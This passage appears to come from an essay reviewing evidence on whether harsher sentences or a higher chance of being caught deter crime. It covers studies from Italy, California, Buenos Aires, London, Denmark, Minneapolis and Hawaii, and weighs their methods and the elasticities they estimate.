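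This is a problem for one of the best-known findings in favour of severity, from Steven Levitt's 1998 comparison of juvenile and adult crime across American states. Between 1978 and 1993 punishment per crime fell by 20 per cent for juveniles and rose by 60 per cent for adults, while violent crime rose by 107 per cent among juveniles and 52 per cent among adults. Levitt estimated that juvenile violent crime would have risen by only 74 per cent if juvenile punishment had kept pace with adult punishment, which implies an elasticity of about −0.4. But he used yearly data, and he measured punishment by the number of young people in custody, which has the same faults as the number of prisoners per head.

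*Crime and Expected Punishment* (Randi Hjalmarsson, 2009) tested whether teenagers know that the courts get tougher, using a national survey that interviewed young men every year. They noticed the change. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which their state treats people as adults. Self-reported car theft, petty theft, larger theft, drug selling and assault all fell slightly, but none of the falls was statistically significant. The largest was 1.3 percentage points, for thefts under $50. This test is less sharp than the Florida one, because respondents may not report their crimes honestly and yearly interviews are too far apart to catch a sudden change.

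When someone turns 18, the chance of being locked up after an arrest rises along with the length of the sentence. Both studies are usually cited as evidence about severity, but their results are therefore evidence against raising the chance of imprisonment after an arrest as well as against longer sentences, at least for teenagers. They are not evidence about the effect of raising the chance of arrest, which does not change at 18.

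### Italy's collective pardon

The best evidence that longer sentences deter comes from Italy. In July 2006, with prisons badly overcrowded, the Italian parliament took three years off most prisoners' sentences. More than a third of the prison population, almost 22,000 people, went free on 1 August. But anyone pardoned who committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the time the pardon had cancelled.

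The pardon gave otherwise similar people different penalties for reoffending. Suppose two men had the same sentence but one had entered prison a year earlier. On the day of the pardon, he had one year left to serve and the other man had two. Both were released, but for any serious new crime the second man faced one more year in prison than the first.

Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 of these people for seven months, and 11.5 per cent went back to prison on a new charge. They grouped people by original sentence and split each group at the median amount of cancelled time. Of those with more cancelled time, 10.2 per cent returned to prison, compared with 12.9 per cent of those with less. Each extra month of threatened prison time reduced the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points.

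To get an elasticity, they took the sentence that people expected for a new crime to be the average original sentence, 39 months, plus the average cancelled time, 14.5 months:

−0.0016 × 53.5 / 0.115 = −0.74

More people reoffend over a full year, so the same 0.16 points is a smaller share of the total and the elasticity falls to about −0.45, still several times the California figure.

Under the pardon, every extra month of threatened prison was also a month less served, so the data cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of early release. Drago and colleagues assumed that time served has no effect on reoffending. They cited Ilyana Kuziemko's research in the US state of Georgia, where longer stays reduced reoffending. If that held in Italy, their estimate of the threat's effect would be too low. If prison instead slightly increases reoffending, as Nagin, Cullen and Jonson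 allowed in their review, some of the Italian fall came from early release. But early release could explain the whole fall only if a 10 per cent longer stay raised reoffending by about 5 per cent. That is large for an effect the reviewers called mild, so the threat probably accounts for much of the fall.

Each person released knew exactly how many months he faced, and he had just left prison. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has reviewed this research, suggests that the experience may have given the prospect of punishment unusual psychological power. Nobody receives such a personal warning when a legislature raises the maximum sentence for burglary. Drago and colleagues doubted that their result would apply to people who had never been in prison.

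Crime still rose after the release, despite the threat. Buonanno and Raphael estimated from national figures that each year of imprisonment cancelled by the pardon led to 14 to 18 more crimes, mostly thefts and robberies. After allowing for the deterrence that Drago and colleagues had found, they estimated that the loss of incapacitation alone would have added 17 to 21 crimes, so the threat offset only a small part of that increase.

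### Laws that add years for particular crimes

In June 1982, California voters approved Proposition 8, which added five years to the sentence for a serious felony for each earlier serious felony conviction. Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt (1999), in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, pointed out that people given these longer sentences would have gone to prison anyway. The law could therefore have no incapacitating effect until the sentences they would have received without it had ended, so any earlier fall in crime had to come from deterrence. They compared crimes covered by the law with other crimes, in California and in the rest of the country, and found that the covered crimes fell by about 4 per cent in the first year.

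Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, objected that Kessler and Levitt had used figures for only every other year. After filling in the missing years, they found that the covered crimes had begun to fall before the vote and kept falling at much the same rate afterwards. Levitt defended the original study in a reply, but Steven Raphael sided with the critics in a commentary on the exchange.

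Kessler and Levitt claimed that covered crimes fell further than other crimes, so an earlier start to the fall does not by itself refute them. But their comparison is valid only if the two kinds of crime would have moved in parallel without the law, which is hard to check with figures for alternate years. A 4 per cent effect that depends on which years are in the data is hard to rely on.

Two studies of gun crime also had different results. Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where prison terms were far longer than under state law. In *Prison Sentence Enhancements*, Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig (2003) compared homicide arrests among adults in Richmond with those among juveniles, and the city's gun homicide rate with that of other cities where homicide had followed a similar trend before the programme.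 Neither comparison showed any deterrent effect, but homicide numbers in a single city vary so much from year to year that a modest effect would be easy to miss.

In *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration Using Sentencing Enhancements* (2012), David Abrams used data from around 500 US police jurisdictions to study "add-on" laws, which many states had passed to lengthen sentences for crimes committed with a gun. Gun robberies were about 6 per cent lower one year after such a law, 14 per cent lower after two years and 16 per cent lower after three. Abrams calculated an elasticity of about −0.1, close to the one from California. He attributed the fall to deterrence because most people convicted of these crimes would have spent those first three years in prison even without the add-on.

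However, Abrams studied two kinds of law and two crimes, and found a clear effect in only one of the four combinations, gun robbery after add-on laws. Gun assaults hardly changed after add-on laws, and mandatory minimum sentences had no definite effect on either crime. The timing is also awkward, because gun robberies began to fall about a year before the add-on laws took effect. Abrams attributed this to the publicity when legislatures passed them.

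The larger problem is the crime data. Police departments report to the FBI voluntarily, and a zero in the files can mean either no crimes or no report. New York City's monthly count of gun robberies drops from 251 to zero in the middle of 2002, and Abrams's data include the zeros as real counts. Filling such gaps by a different statistical method makes the fall in gun robberies after the new laws much less clear. Extending the sample from about 40 per cent of the American population to 80 per cent weakens the result further, and some versions of the regression then show gun robberies going up. The finding may be right, but it depends too much on these choices to be strong evidence that severity deters.

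An older example is drink-driving in Finland, which doubled the maximum prison term from two years to four in 1950 and raised it to eight for fatal accidents in 1957. In *Deterring the Drinking Driver* (1982), Ross found no obvious fall in accidents or deaths after these changes. He thought the low risk of being caught was part of the reason, since a driver who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care how long the sentence is.

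### The death penalty

Researchers have spent decades trying to measure whether execution, the most severe penalty, prevents murder. A US National Research Council committee chaired by Nagin reviewed the studies published since American executions resumed in the 1970s. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), the committee concluded that these studies are not informative about whether capital punishment lowers, raises or has no effect on the homicide rate, and it recommended against using them to decide policy. One main reason was that the studies ignored the prison sentences murderers receive when they are not sentenced to death, although what matters is how much deterrence the risk of execution adds to those sentences. The other was that the studies made implausible assumptions about what potential murderers believe the risk of execution to be. The committee's conclusion is about the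 quality of the research, so it is not evidence for or against deterrence.

### Diminishing returns to sentence length

Nagin prefers the flattening curve to the straight line largely because of these imprisonment studies. The table gives an invented example of each. On the straight line, each year added to the sentence for burglary prevents another 31 burglaries, while on the flattening curve, every two years added prevent half as many as the previous two.

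| Sentence | Burglaries, straight line | Burglaries, flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 938 | 840 |
| 8 years | 752 | 700 |
| 10 years | 690 | 690 |
| 12 years | 628 | 685 |

A ten-year sentence prevents 310 burglaries on both the straight line and the curve. Going from ten years to twelve prevents another 62 on the straight line but only five on the curve. A researcher studying that change on the curve would probably detect no effect and might report that severity does not deter, even though the threat of prison was preventing nearly a third of all burglaries. If severity had no effect, every entry in the column would be 1,000.

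California's third strike fits the flattening curve, since it added about 17 years to a term of about five and had at most a modest effect. Nagin's evidence for the steep part of the curve is an experiment in which the threat of a short spell in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. The Italian results also suggest that the curve flattens. An extra month of threatened prison reduced returns to prison by 0.23 percentage points among people whose original sentence was under 19 months, by 0.13 points among those with more than 50 months, and by 0.06 points among those with more than 69 months. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. Drago and colleagues concluded that the more dangerous prisoners are not deterred. But people with long records probably also expect long sentences next time, and an extra month is a smaller proportion of a long sentence. The data cannot separate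 these explanations, and the differences among the groups below 69 months are within the margin of error.

The studies of 18-year-olds are harder to reconcile with diminishing returns. Juvenile sentences are comparatively short, so if added time deters most when sentences are short, the move to adult court should produce a clear drop in crime. Lee and McCrary's explanation is that these teenagers hardly look ahead, which would mean that longer sentences add little deterrence beyond a very short time in custody. That is possible, but it would also mean that returns diminish at different points for different people. Nobody has followed one group of people through a whole range of sentence lengths. The case for diminishing returns combines results for Californian felons, Italian prisoners and people who owed fines, and these groups may differ in much more than the sentences they faced.

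The evidence is stronger for long sentences, which are the ones American legislators have mostly been lengthening. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that very long mandatory sentences, such as California's, are difficult to justify by deterrence. If the flattening curve is right, a state could also shorten its longest sentences without losing much deterrence, though only up to a point. In the table, cutting a ten-year sentence to eight years leads to ten more burglaries, and cutting it to two years leads to 150 more.

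## Natural experiments with the chance of being caught

Whether California would do better to spend its third-strike money on police depends on how much crime extra police prevent. Simple comparisons wrongly make police look useless, probably because governments hire more police where crime is high. Draca, Machin and Witt (2008), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, compared 42 police areas in England and Wales and found that areas with 10 per cent more officers had about 8 per cent more crime. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, cite a survey in which 18 of 22 studies found either no relationship or more crime where there were more police. This error is the opposite of the one in comparisons of American states, where overloaded courts made punishment look more effective than it was.

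In 1997 Steven Levitt tried to get round this problem by using elections. American cities hire more police in years when there is an election for mayor or governor, and elections should not otherwise affect crime. Levitt reported that more police reduced violent crime, but Justin McCrary found a programming error, and the corrected estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Several later researchers used terrorism threats instead, because governments that fear an attack move police for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime.

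### Guards in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police around the clock at every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. Di Tella and Schargrodsky obtained police records of car thefts from April to December for three neighbourhoods with 876 blocks, 37 of which had a guarded building. The records miss few thefts because most owners need a police report to claim on their insurance.

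Before the attack, car theft was about as common on these 37 blocks as elsewhere. Afterwards each guarded block had 0.081 fewer thefts a month than the trend on distant blocks would predict. The distant blocks averaged 0.108, so the guards appeared to have cut theft by 75 per cent. Di Tella and Schargrodsky attributed this to deterrence, because arresting car thieves would have reduced theft throughout the neighbourhood and not just beside the guards. Over the whole period they found no effect one block away. Thefts there fell in August, the first full month after the attack. The two suggest that thieves needed time to learn that the guards never left their posts.

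The police also banned parking outside some of the buildings, but Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that the ban removed at most 11 per cent of the parking space on guarded blocks, far too little to explain the fall in thefts. Each month, guarding one block cost about $3,400 and prevented the theft of about $680 worth of cars.

To calculate an elasticity, Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated that one neighbourhood had previously had 0.31 officers per block at any given time. A permanent guard therefore increased police presence by 223 per cent. Thefts fell by 75 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about −0.33 (−0.75 / 2.23). If only 60 per cent of officers were really on patrol, the elasticity is −0.17. As with California's third strike, the change is so large that the estimate depends on the method of calculation. If the elasticity is constant, cutting thefts to a quarter by raising police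 presence to 3.2 times its old level implies an elasticity of about −1.2.

Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2014) re-analysed the data in a chapter also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and argued that the thieves may simply have moved. They divided the unguarded blocks into near ones, within three blocks of a guard, and far ones. They compared blocks only if they were in the same neighbourhood and had identical theft records before the attack. Guarded blocks did no better than far ones, while near blocks each had 0.06 more thefts a month. They also found that the original result came mainly from one neighbourhood, Belgrano, and that the fall in thefts elsewhere was not statistically significant.

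Their own comparison is also fragile. Only 21 guarded blocks had exact matches, and 15 of those had no recorded car thefts before the attack, so there was little theft for the guards to prevent. Displacement also can't explain the whole rise nearby. Thefts rose by about 13 a month across 218 near blocks, but by the original estimate the guards would have driven only about two a month from the 21 guarded blocks. The rest may have been chance, or the police may have neglected the surrounding streets, since one police station had to reassign more than a third of its officers to guard duty. The government brought in replacements from desk jobs, but nobody has block-by-block figures for patrols. Donohue and colleagues conclude that the data do not support firm inferences. If thieves did move to nearby blocks, they were still responding to the guards, but the city had no less crime as a result.

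### Terror alerts in Washington

Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, studied the four times the US government raised its terror alert level between March 2002 and July 2003, for periods of five days to a month. Four events leave less room for coincidence than a single attack. Each time, the Washington police put more officers on the streets. Crime across the city fell by about seven offences a day, from an average of 110. In the district that contains the National Mall, the White House and Congress, it fell by about 15 per cent. It did not rise in the other districts, so there was no sign that offenders had moved.

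A shortage of tourists to rob is unlikely to explain the drop in crime. Midday ridership on the city's underground, which Klick and Tabarrok used as a measure of tourism, fell by less than 3 per cent during alerts. Burglary, which does not depend on tourists, also fell near the Mall.

The elasticity is less certain than the fall in crime. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that the police switched from three eight-hour shifts to two 12-hour ones, which would put 50 per cent more officers on the street at any time. Dividing the 15 per cent fall in crime by this 50 per cent increase gives an elasticity of −0.3, but the police would neither confirm nor deny the change in shifts. They also switched on security cameras around the Mall during alerts, so the cameras may have caused some of the effect.

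Most of the fall was in thefts of and from cars. Klick and Tabarrok put the fall in these thefts near the Mall at 43 per cent, but they appear to have divided by the number of thefts on alert days. The fall is about 30 per cent of the number expected without an alert. They found no change in violent crime, but the district probably had only about four violent crimes a day, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of 15 per cent, as large as the fall in crime overall.

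### London after the July 2005 bombings

Draca, Machin and Witt had a record of the hours that police officers worked in each borough, which earlier researchers lacked. After four bombs exploded on London's transport system on 7 July 2005, the police sent extra officers to five central boroughs for six weeks. Hours worked per resident rose by about 35 per cent there relative to the rest of London, and crime fell by about 11 per cent. Most of the extra hours were overtime, so the other boroughs did not lose police. The implied elasticity of crime with respect to police hours is −0.32, and the published version of the study (2011) gives −0.3 to −0.4.

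Besides bringing more police, the bombings led commuters to take different routes and kept some tourists away, which may have left thieves with fewer victims. Draca and colleagues argue that policing still explains the fall in crime, partly because the fall lasted only about as long as the extra policing. The types of crime that fell also fit this explanation. Theft, robbery and violence, which often happen in public, fell as a group, while burglary and criminal damage, which are more common in residential areas or at night, did not. They found no strong evidence that crime had moved to other boroughs or been delayed until the police left. However, allowing each borough its own trend halves the estimated fall in crime, so the size of the effect is less certain than the small margin of error suggests.

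Similar findings also come from settings unrelated to terrorism. *The Effect of Private Police on Crime* reports that when a private university added patrols within an arbitrary boundary, crime in adjacent city blocks fell by 43 to 73 per cent.

### Larger police forces in American cities

These deployments were short or covered small areas. A city deciding whether to hire officers needs to know what a larger force would do in ordinary times. Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, studied 242 American cities between 1960 and 2010 and blamed the weak results of earlier studies of police numbers and crime largely on bad counts of police. The FBI's figures show 28,614 officers in New York in 2003, about a quarter fewer than the year before, but the department's own records show 36,700. A researcher using the FBI's figures would conclude that New York had lost thousands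 of officers and rehired most of them a year later. If crime didn't change in response, the researcher would take that as evidence that police don't affect it.

To correct for such errors, Chalfin and McCrary compared the FBI's numbers with a separate Census Bureau survey. A real change in the size of a force should appear in both, while a clerical mistake will usually appear in only one. The corrected estimates of the effects were four or five times as large as those in earlier studies that used ordinary variation in police numbers. A police force that is 10 per cent larger is associated with about 6.7 per cent fewer murders, 5.6 per cent fewer robberies and 2.3 per cent fewer burglaries. The estimate for murder has a wide margin of error, 4.8 percentage points either way, but it excludes zero, which earlier studies of murder could not do. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of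 Police on Crime*, acknowledges that the finding of a larger effect on violent crime than on property crime is controversial.

Klick and Tabarrok are among those who doubt that patrols can prevent murder, because police rarely witness murders and many happen at home between people who know each other. Both findings could be right, because a larger force does more than patrol. Over several years it may solve more shootings and arrest more violent people, some of whom would otherwise have killed. But part of that effect is incapacitation, and Chalfin and McCrary estimate the total effect of police without separating incapacitation from deterrence. They also had no outside event to explain why some cities hired more officers than others. If cities hired because they expected more crime, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

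They calculate that an extra dollar spent on police saves victims $1.63. This result depends heavily on murder, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the cost of serious crime in their figures. If police prevented only property crime, even a strong effect would not save victims enough to justify hiring more of them.

### Guards and catchers

All of these studies measured police presence, not how often offenders got caught. A visible officer can prevent a crime without changing the proportion of crimes that end in arrest.

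Suppose that thieves steal 40 of the 1,000 cars parked in a district each month, and the police catch the thief in one case in ten. The city then posts guards beside 250 of the cars. Anyone who tried to steal one of those would certainly be caught, so nobody tries. If the thieves don't switch to unguarded cars, thefts fall by a quarter, to 30 a month, but arrests also fall, from four to three, so the chance of arrest for a theft is still one in ten.

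Why the thieves stayed away matters for the theory. If they feared arrest, they were responding to certainty, since the guards raised the chance of apprehension for those cars from 10 to 100 per cent. But perhaps they just expected the guard to stop them from driving off. In that case they would have stayed away even if car theft carried no penalty, as they would from a car locked in a garage. In Becker's equation, such a guard reduces the gain from the crime, Y, and this deterrent effect doesn't depend on the chance or size of the punishment.

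Nagin distinguishes between these two roles of the police. As guards, or "sentinels", they make a target unattractive before anyone commits a crime. As "apprehension agents", they catch people who have already committed one. He thinks the evidence for deterrence is much stronger for sentinels. The guards in Buenos Aires were almost purely sentinels, and the officers at London's stations mostly were. Randomised trials of patrols at crime hot spots have the same limitation. The studies support putting officers where people can see them, but they are much weaker evidence on whether solving more crimes afterwards would deter anyone.

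### Denmark's DNA database

A DNA database is a purer test of the chance of being caught. It does nothing to protect a target, because it helps the police only after the crime, when DNA from the scene matches a profile on file. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, studied a reform that greatly enlarged Denmark's database. Until May 2005 the police could register only suspects in the most serious cases, and only when the profile was essential to the investigation. The reform let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum of at least 18 months in prison. The share of charged people who entered the database rose from 4 per cent in May to almost 40 per cent in October. (Over the summer many officers were on holiday and sampling kits were short.)

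People charged shortly before the reform should resemble those charged shortly after it, except that more of the later group had given DNA. Anker and colleagues left out the summer months and compared the two groups' later records. Most people in the later group were still unregistered, so the researchers scaled up the difference. For example, if registration was 36 percentage points more common in the later group and reoffending was 2.3 points lower, the effect on each registered person would be 2.3 / 0.36, or about 6.4 points. They estimated that registration reduced reoffending by 6.5 points in the first year, a fall of 42 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least three years. The effect was larger for first-time offenders and was not statistically significant for older offenders.

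These figures count charges in police records, which depend on both how much crime people commit and how often the police identify them. The database helps the police solve crimes, so a registered man who offends as often as before will be charged more often. This rise in detection hides some of the deterrence.

Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at how quickly each charge followed the crime. The laboratory can take up to four weeks to process a sample, so the database cannot have led the police to somebody they charged almost at once. Perhaps they caught him in the act, or the victim knew him. A fall in these fast charges should mean that registered people are committing fewer crimes. Slow charges reflect both effects. The table applies this reasoning to invented figures for two equal groups of offenders.

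| | Crimes committed (unknown) | Fast charges | Slow charges | Chance of a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the database | 400 | 100 | 40 | 35.0% |
| In the database | 300 | 75 | 40 | 38.3% |

The researcher sees only the charges. Fast charges are 25 per cent lower in the registered group, so she infers that the group committed 25 per cent fewer crimes. Slow charges should then have fallen by the same share, to 30, so the other ten must come from DNA matches. The chance of a charge has risen by 3.3 percentage points, or about 9.5 per cent, which gives an elasticity of −25 / 9.5, or about −2.6. If she had counted all charges together, she would have seen a fall of only 18 per cent.

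The real results are close to these figures. Anker and colleagues estimate that registration made the police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender, and that the elasticity over three years was −2.7. Certainty here means the chance that the police identify and charge the offender, which is close to what Nagin means by apprehension. DNA evidence may also make conviction more likely after a charge, so some of the deterrence may come from that later stage.

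The method assumes that registration does not change the share of crimes the police solve quickly. If registered offenders gave up impulsive crimes but kept committing carefully planned ones, fast charges would fall by more than crime did. The elasticity also divides a large change in behaviour by a small change in detection, so a small error in the change in detection would alter it a lot.

A more basic difficulty is that people respond to the risk they perceive. The police took a DNA sample from everyone they registered, which gave each person a personal warning, like the one the pardoned Italian prisoners received. Somebody who has just given a sample may think he will certainly be caught next time. If he believes his risk has risen by 30 percentage points when it has risen by three, we can learn little from his response about what would happen if detectives became 10 per cent better at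 their jobs without publicity.

Jennifer Doleac's earlier research in seven American states found smaller effects. According to Undark's *Do DNA Databases Make Would-Be Criminals Think Twice?*, violent offenders who had given DNA were 17 per cent less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders 6 per cent less likely. Better detection offsets some of the deterrence in those figures, so they probably understate it. The American study covered convicted felons leaving prison, whereas the Danish reform reached people the police had only charged, many for the first time.

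### Police compared with longer sentences

Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economics of deterrence and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Their conclusion concerns the weight of the evidence. The estimated elasticities overlap, with most of the police estimates above lying between about −0.2 and −0.7 and the prominent estimates for sentence length between −0.06 and −0.74.

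Comparing those two ranges can mislead, however. A 1 per cent larger police force probably raises the chance of arrest by less than 1 per cent, so an elasticity for police will understate the response to the chance of arrest. The Danish study, published four years after the review, fits this explanation because its elasticity for detection is several times as large as most of those for police. But it covers one reform in one country, and only people who had already been charged with a crime. For other people, the evidence that a higher chance of arrest deters crime still comes mostly from studies of visible police.

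## Randomised trials of patrols and of small, prompt penalties

In a randomised trial, researchers assign extra policing or stricter supervision by lot, instead of relying on a terrorist attack or a mass pardon to create a comparison. The places or people chosen therefore differ from the others only by chance. These trials are expensive and politically difficult, and the one in Minneapolis cost about a million dollars.

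### Patrols at hot spots

In the early 1970s the Kansas City police roughly doubled patrol cars in five beats, withdrew them from five others except to answer calls, and left five unchanged. Crime did not change by a statistically significant amount, which persuaded many American police chiefs that patrols were useless. Sherman and Weisburd (1992), in *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?*, argued that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With only 15 beats, even a 300 per cent rise in reported street robberies where patrols had stopped was not statistically significant, because it amounted to less than one extra robbery a month. Nobody had measured how much patrol each beat received, and cars answering calls may have given the "no patrol" beats almost as much as the normal ones.

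The Kansas City patrols also covered whole beats, while crime clusters in a few places. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses produced more than half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd therefore chose 110 of these "hot spots", each a cluster of about 15 addresses, and randomly selected 55 for extra patrols for a year from December 1988. Officers in marked cars were to spend three hours a day at each, coming and going unpredictably between 11 a.m. and 3 a.m. During evening observations, observers found police cars present 12.8 per cent of the time at these hot spots, compared with 4.5 per cent at the other 55.

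Over the first six and a half months, calls about crime were 13 per cent lower at the hot spots with extra patrols, relative to the others. Most of these calls concerned fights, vandalism, drug dealing and other lesser offences. Serious crimes fell by only 5 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant, although reports of robbery fell by more than 20 per cent. Preventing each call took about 41 hours of patrol, or roughly $1,000 if the city had to hire the officers.

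The 13 per cent figure leaves out the part of the year when the trial went wrong. The police cut the extra patrols in mid-June because summer calls had risen, and a new dispatch system caused errors in the October data. According to CrimeSolutions' *Minneapolis (MN) Hot Spots Experiment*, the researchers analysed four periods and preferred the one that ended on 31 July. That choice is defensible because the trial was meant to test extra patrols, but they could make it only after the trial had gone wrong. Their final paper, *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995), gives a range of 6 to 13 per cent.

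The observers also recorded disorder, including drug dealing, fights, begging and loud music. They saw it 4 per cent of the time at ordinary hot spots and 2 per cent of the time at those with extra patrols. The officers' presence alone cannot explain a fall by half. Police were absent 95.5 per cent of the time at ordinary hot spots and 87.2 per cent at the others, so if all disorder stopped whenever a police car was there and resumed as usual when it left, disorder would have fallen by only about 9 per cent. Sherman and Weisburd call the rest of the reduction residual deterrence, and suggest moving patrols from one hot spot to another to get more of it.

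Any drop in disorder after the police left bears on the distinction between guards and catchers, because officers who have driven away can't physically stop anybody. People must have expected them back, unless the officers had already sent the troublemakers home. Those who expected the police back may have feared arrest or merely an interruption. The observers could also see which hot spots had more police, which may have influenced what they counted as disorder.

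Ariel, Weinborn and Sherman (2016), in *"Soft" Policing at Hot Spots*, tested whether patrols need the threat of arrest to reduce crime by using uniformed civilian staff who had no weapons and few powers of arrest. A later meta-analysis estimated that crime fell by about 8.5 per cent, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance. If the reduction is real, patrols can reduce crime without an officer's power to arrest people on the spot, though civilian staff can still call the police.

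### How much crime falls, and whether it moves

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime*, collected 65 studies with 78 tests of hot-spot policing, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Some programmes added patrols, while others tried to fix whatever attracted crime to the place, such as a derelict building used by drug dealers. The average effect was small by the usual conventions. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, argued that those conventions come from psychology and are poorly suited to crime counts. They re-analysed 60 of the tests with a more suitable measure and reported a 16 per cent reduction in crime overall and a 12 per cent reduction in the randomised trials.

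Those percentages are slightly too high. Braga and Weisburd's measure divides the change in crime at ordinary hot spots by the change at treated ones, and the average is 1.16. If both kinds of place start with 100 crimes and the treated ones stay at 100, the ordinary ones rise to 116. The treated places then have 16 fewer crimes than the 116 at ordinary ones, a reduction of 14 per cent. The same correction lowers the figure for randomised trials from 12 per cent to about 11.

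These effects are incremental because the comparison places still had ordinary policing. In one trial at public transport hot spots, where the comparison places had no patrols, crime fell by 21 per cent.

Extra patrols would achieve little if crime just moved around the corner. Sherman and Weisburd had not yet tested for this in 1992, and they called it "a very big if". Of the 78 tests that Braga and colleagues reviewed, 46 measured crime nearby. They concluded that crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding streets than to rise, perhaps because offenders did not know exactly where the extra policing stopped. Braga and Weisburd had usable figures from 26 tests and also found slightly less crime nearby on average, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.089). So there is good reason to doubt that most of the crime moves next door, but weaker evidence that nearby streets benefit. A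 large trial in Bogotá did find modest displacement. The studies usually measured only the areas immediately around a hot spot, so they would miss crime that moved across town.

### Unpaid fines and the "miracle of the cells"

While the patrol trials changed the chance of meeting a police officer, a trial in New Jersey changed what happened to people the authorities had already identified. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski (2008), in *Miracle of the Cells*, studied 198 people on probation who were seriously behind on court-ordered fines and restitution. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first had ordinary probation. The second faced proceedings for violating probation, which could end in jail. The third, in a programme called Project MUSTER, faced the same threat along with intensive supervision and community service.

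| Group | People | Paid everything within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probation | 69 | 13% |
| Threat of jail only | 66 | 39% |
| Threat of jail, intensive supervision and community service | 63 | 34% |

Weisburd and colleagues credited the threat of jail because it worked about as well alone as the full programme did. In groups this small, the 26-point gap between the first two rows has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the threat clearly helped. The margin is wider for the gap between the last two rows, so the extra supervision may have helped or hurt somewhat.

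Nagin finds it telling that the researchers wrote of a "miracle of the cells" and not a "miracle of certainty". Jail was highly likely for those who refused to pay, but the threat also depended on people wanting to avoid jail. The trial cannot show whether certainty or severity matters more, because no group faced either a certain but trivial penalty or a small chance of a long sentence.

The trial does help with a different gap in the evidence, because research on policing does not cover the chance of jail after detection. A court already knows who has not paid, so the chance of being caught was close to 100 per cent in all three groups. The threat raised the chance of jail after that, which mattered a great deal. The same may not hold for burglary, since paying a debt is a single act that a person can do at any time before the hearing.

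A threat of jail cannot make someone pay money he doesn't have. The people selected for the New Jersey trial were more stable and employable than most probationers, though more than half had earned under $250 a week in their last job. In *The Long-Term Impact of Debt Relief for Indigent Defendants*, Bing, Goldstein and colleagues tested the opposite approach with 606 people convicted of misdemeanours in Oklahoma County, cancelling the court debts of some of them. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center, those whose debts were cancelled were less likely to go to jail or face arrest warrants over the next 44 months, and the fines had not reduced crime.

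### Hawaii's HOPE programme

Probation keeps a convicted person out of prison as long as he obeys conditions, such as staying off drugs and keeping appointments. In Honolulu, people could break these conditions repeatedly without consequence, until a probation officer lost patience and asked a judge to send them to prison, sometimes for years. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a programme called HOPE, in which he warned probationers in open court that every violation would lead to jail. They phoned a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed went to jail promptly, usually for a few days, and then resumed probation. Punishment became more likely and much faster, but far less severe.

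Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in 2009 in a trial with 493 probationers. Over a year, the police arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. In the HOPE group, 13 per cent of drug tests were positive, compared with 46 per cent in the other group. Although HOPE jailed people for every failed test, it sent fewer of them to prison in the end, because judges revoked probation for 7 per cent of the HOPE group and 15 per cent of the others.

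Other places copied HOPE, and *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* mentions improved outcomes from similar programmes in Anchorage, Alaska, and Fort Worth, Texas. Still, Lattimore and MacKenzie (2016), in *Does Swift, Certain, and Fair "Work"?*, described the early Hawaiian evidence as promising but unproven. A much larger trial began on the American mainland in 2012.

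*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reported no overall benefit in a trial that randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers at four sites to HOPE or ordinary probation. At two of the sites, judges revoked probation more often for the HOPE group. The programme also added costs for drug tests and serving warrants. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that HOPE was unlikely to produce better outcomes at lower cost for broad classes of moderate- to high-risk probationers, though they left open that it might suit particular groups. Even New York University's Marron Institute, which had promoted the idea, called the findings "not especially favorable" in *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation*.

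The extra revocations are ambiguous, because a programme that tests people constantly will find more violations even if they behave no worse. The Danish DNA database raised the same problem. But closer testing cannot explain why there was no general fall in new crime. Such a fall was the most striking result in Hawaii.

Supporters of HOPE replied that the trial had not tested HOPE itself. *HOPE Probation*, an article defending the original programme, distinguishes HOPE from "swift, certain and fair" sanctions in general, which borrow many of its elements, and argues that the evaluators conflated the two. On this view, a county can jail people promptly for failed drug tests without running HOPE. Perhaps Alm himself made the difference, by persuading probationers that the court wanted them to succeed.

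That could be true, but it would weaken Hawaii as proof that certainty deters. If prompt and certain jail works only with the right judge, the 2009 results were partly due to the judge.

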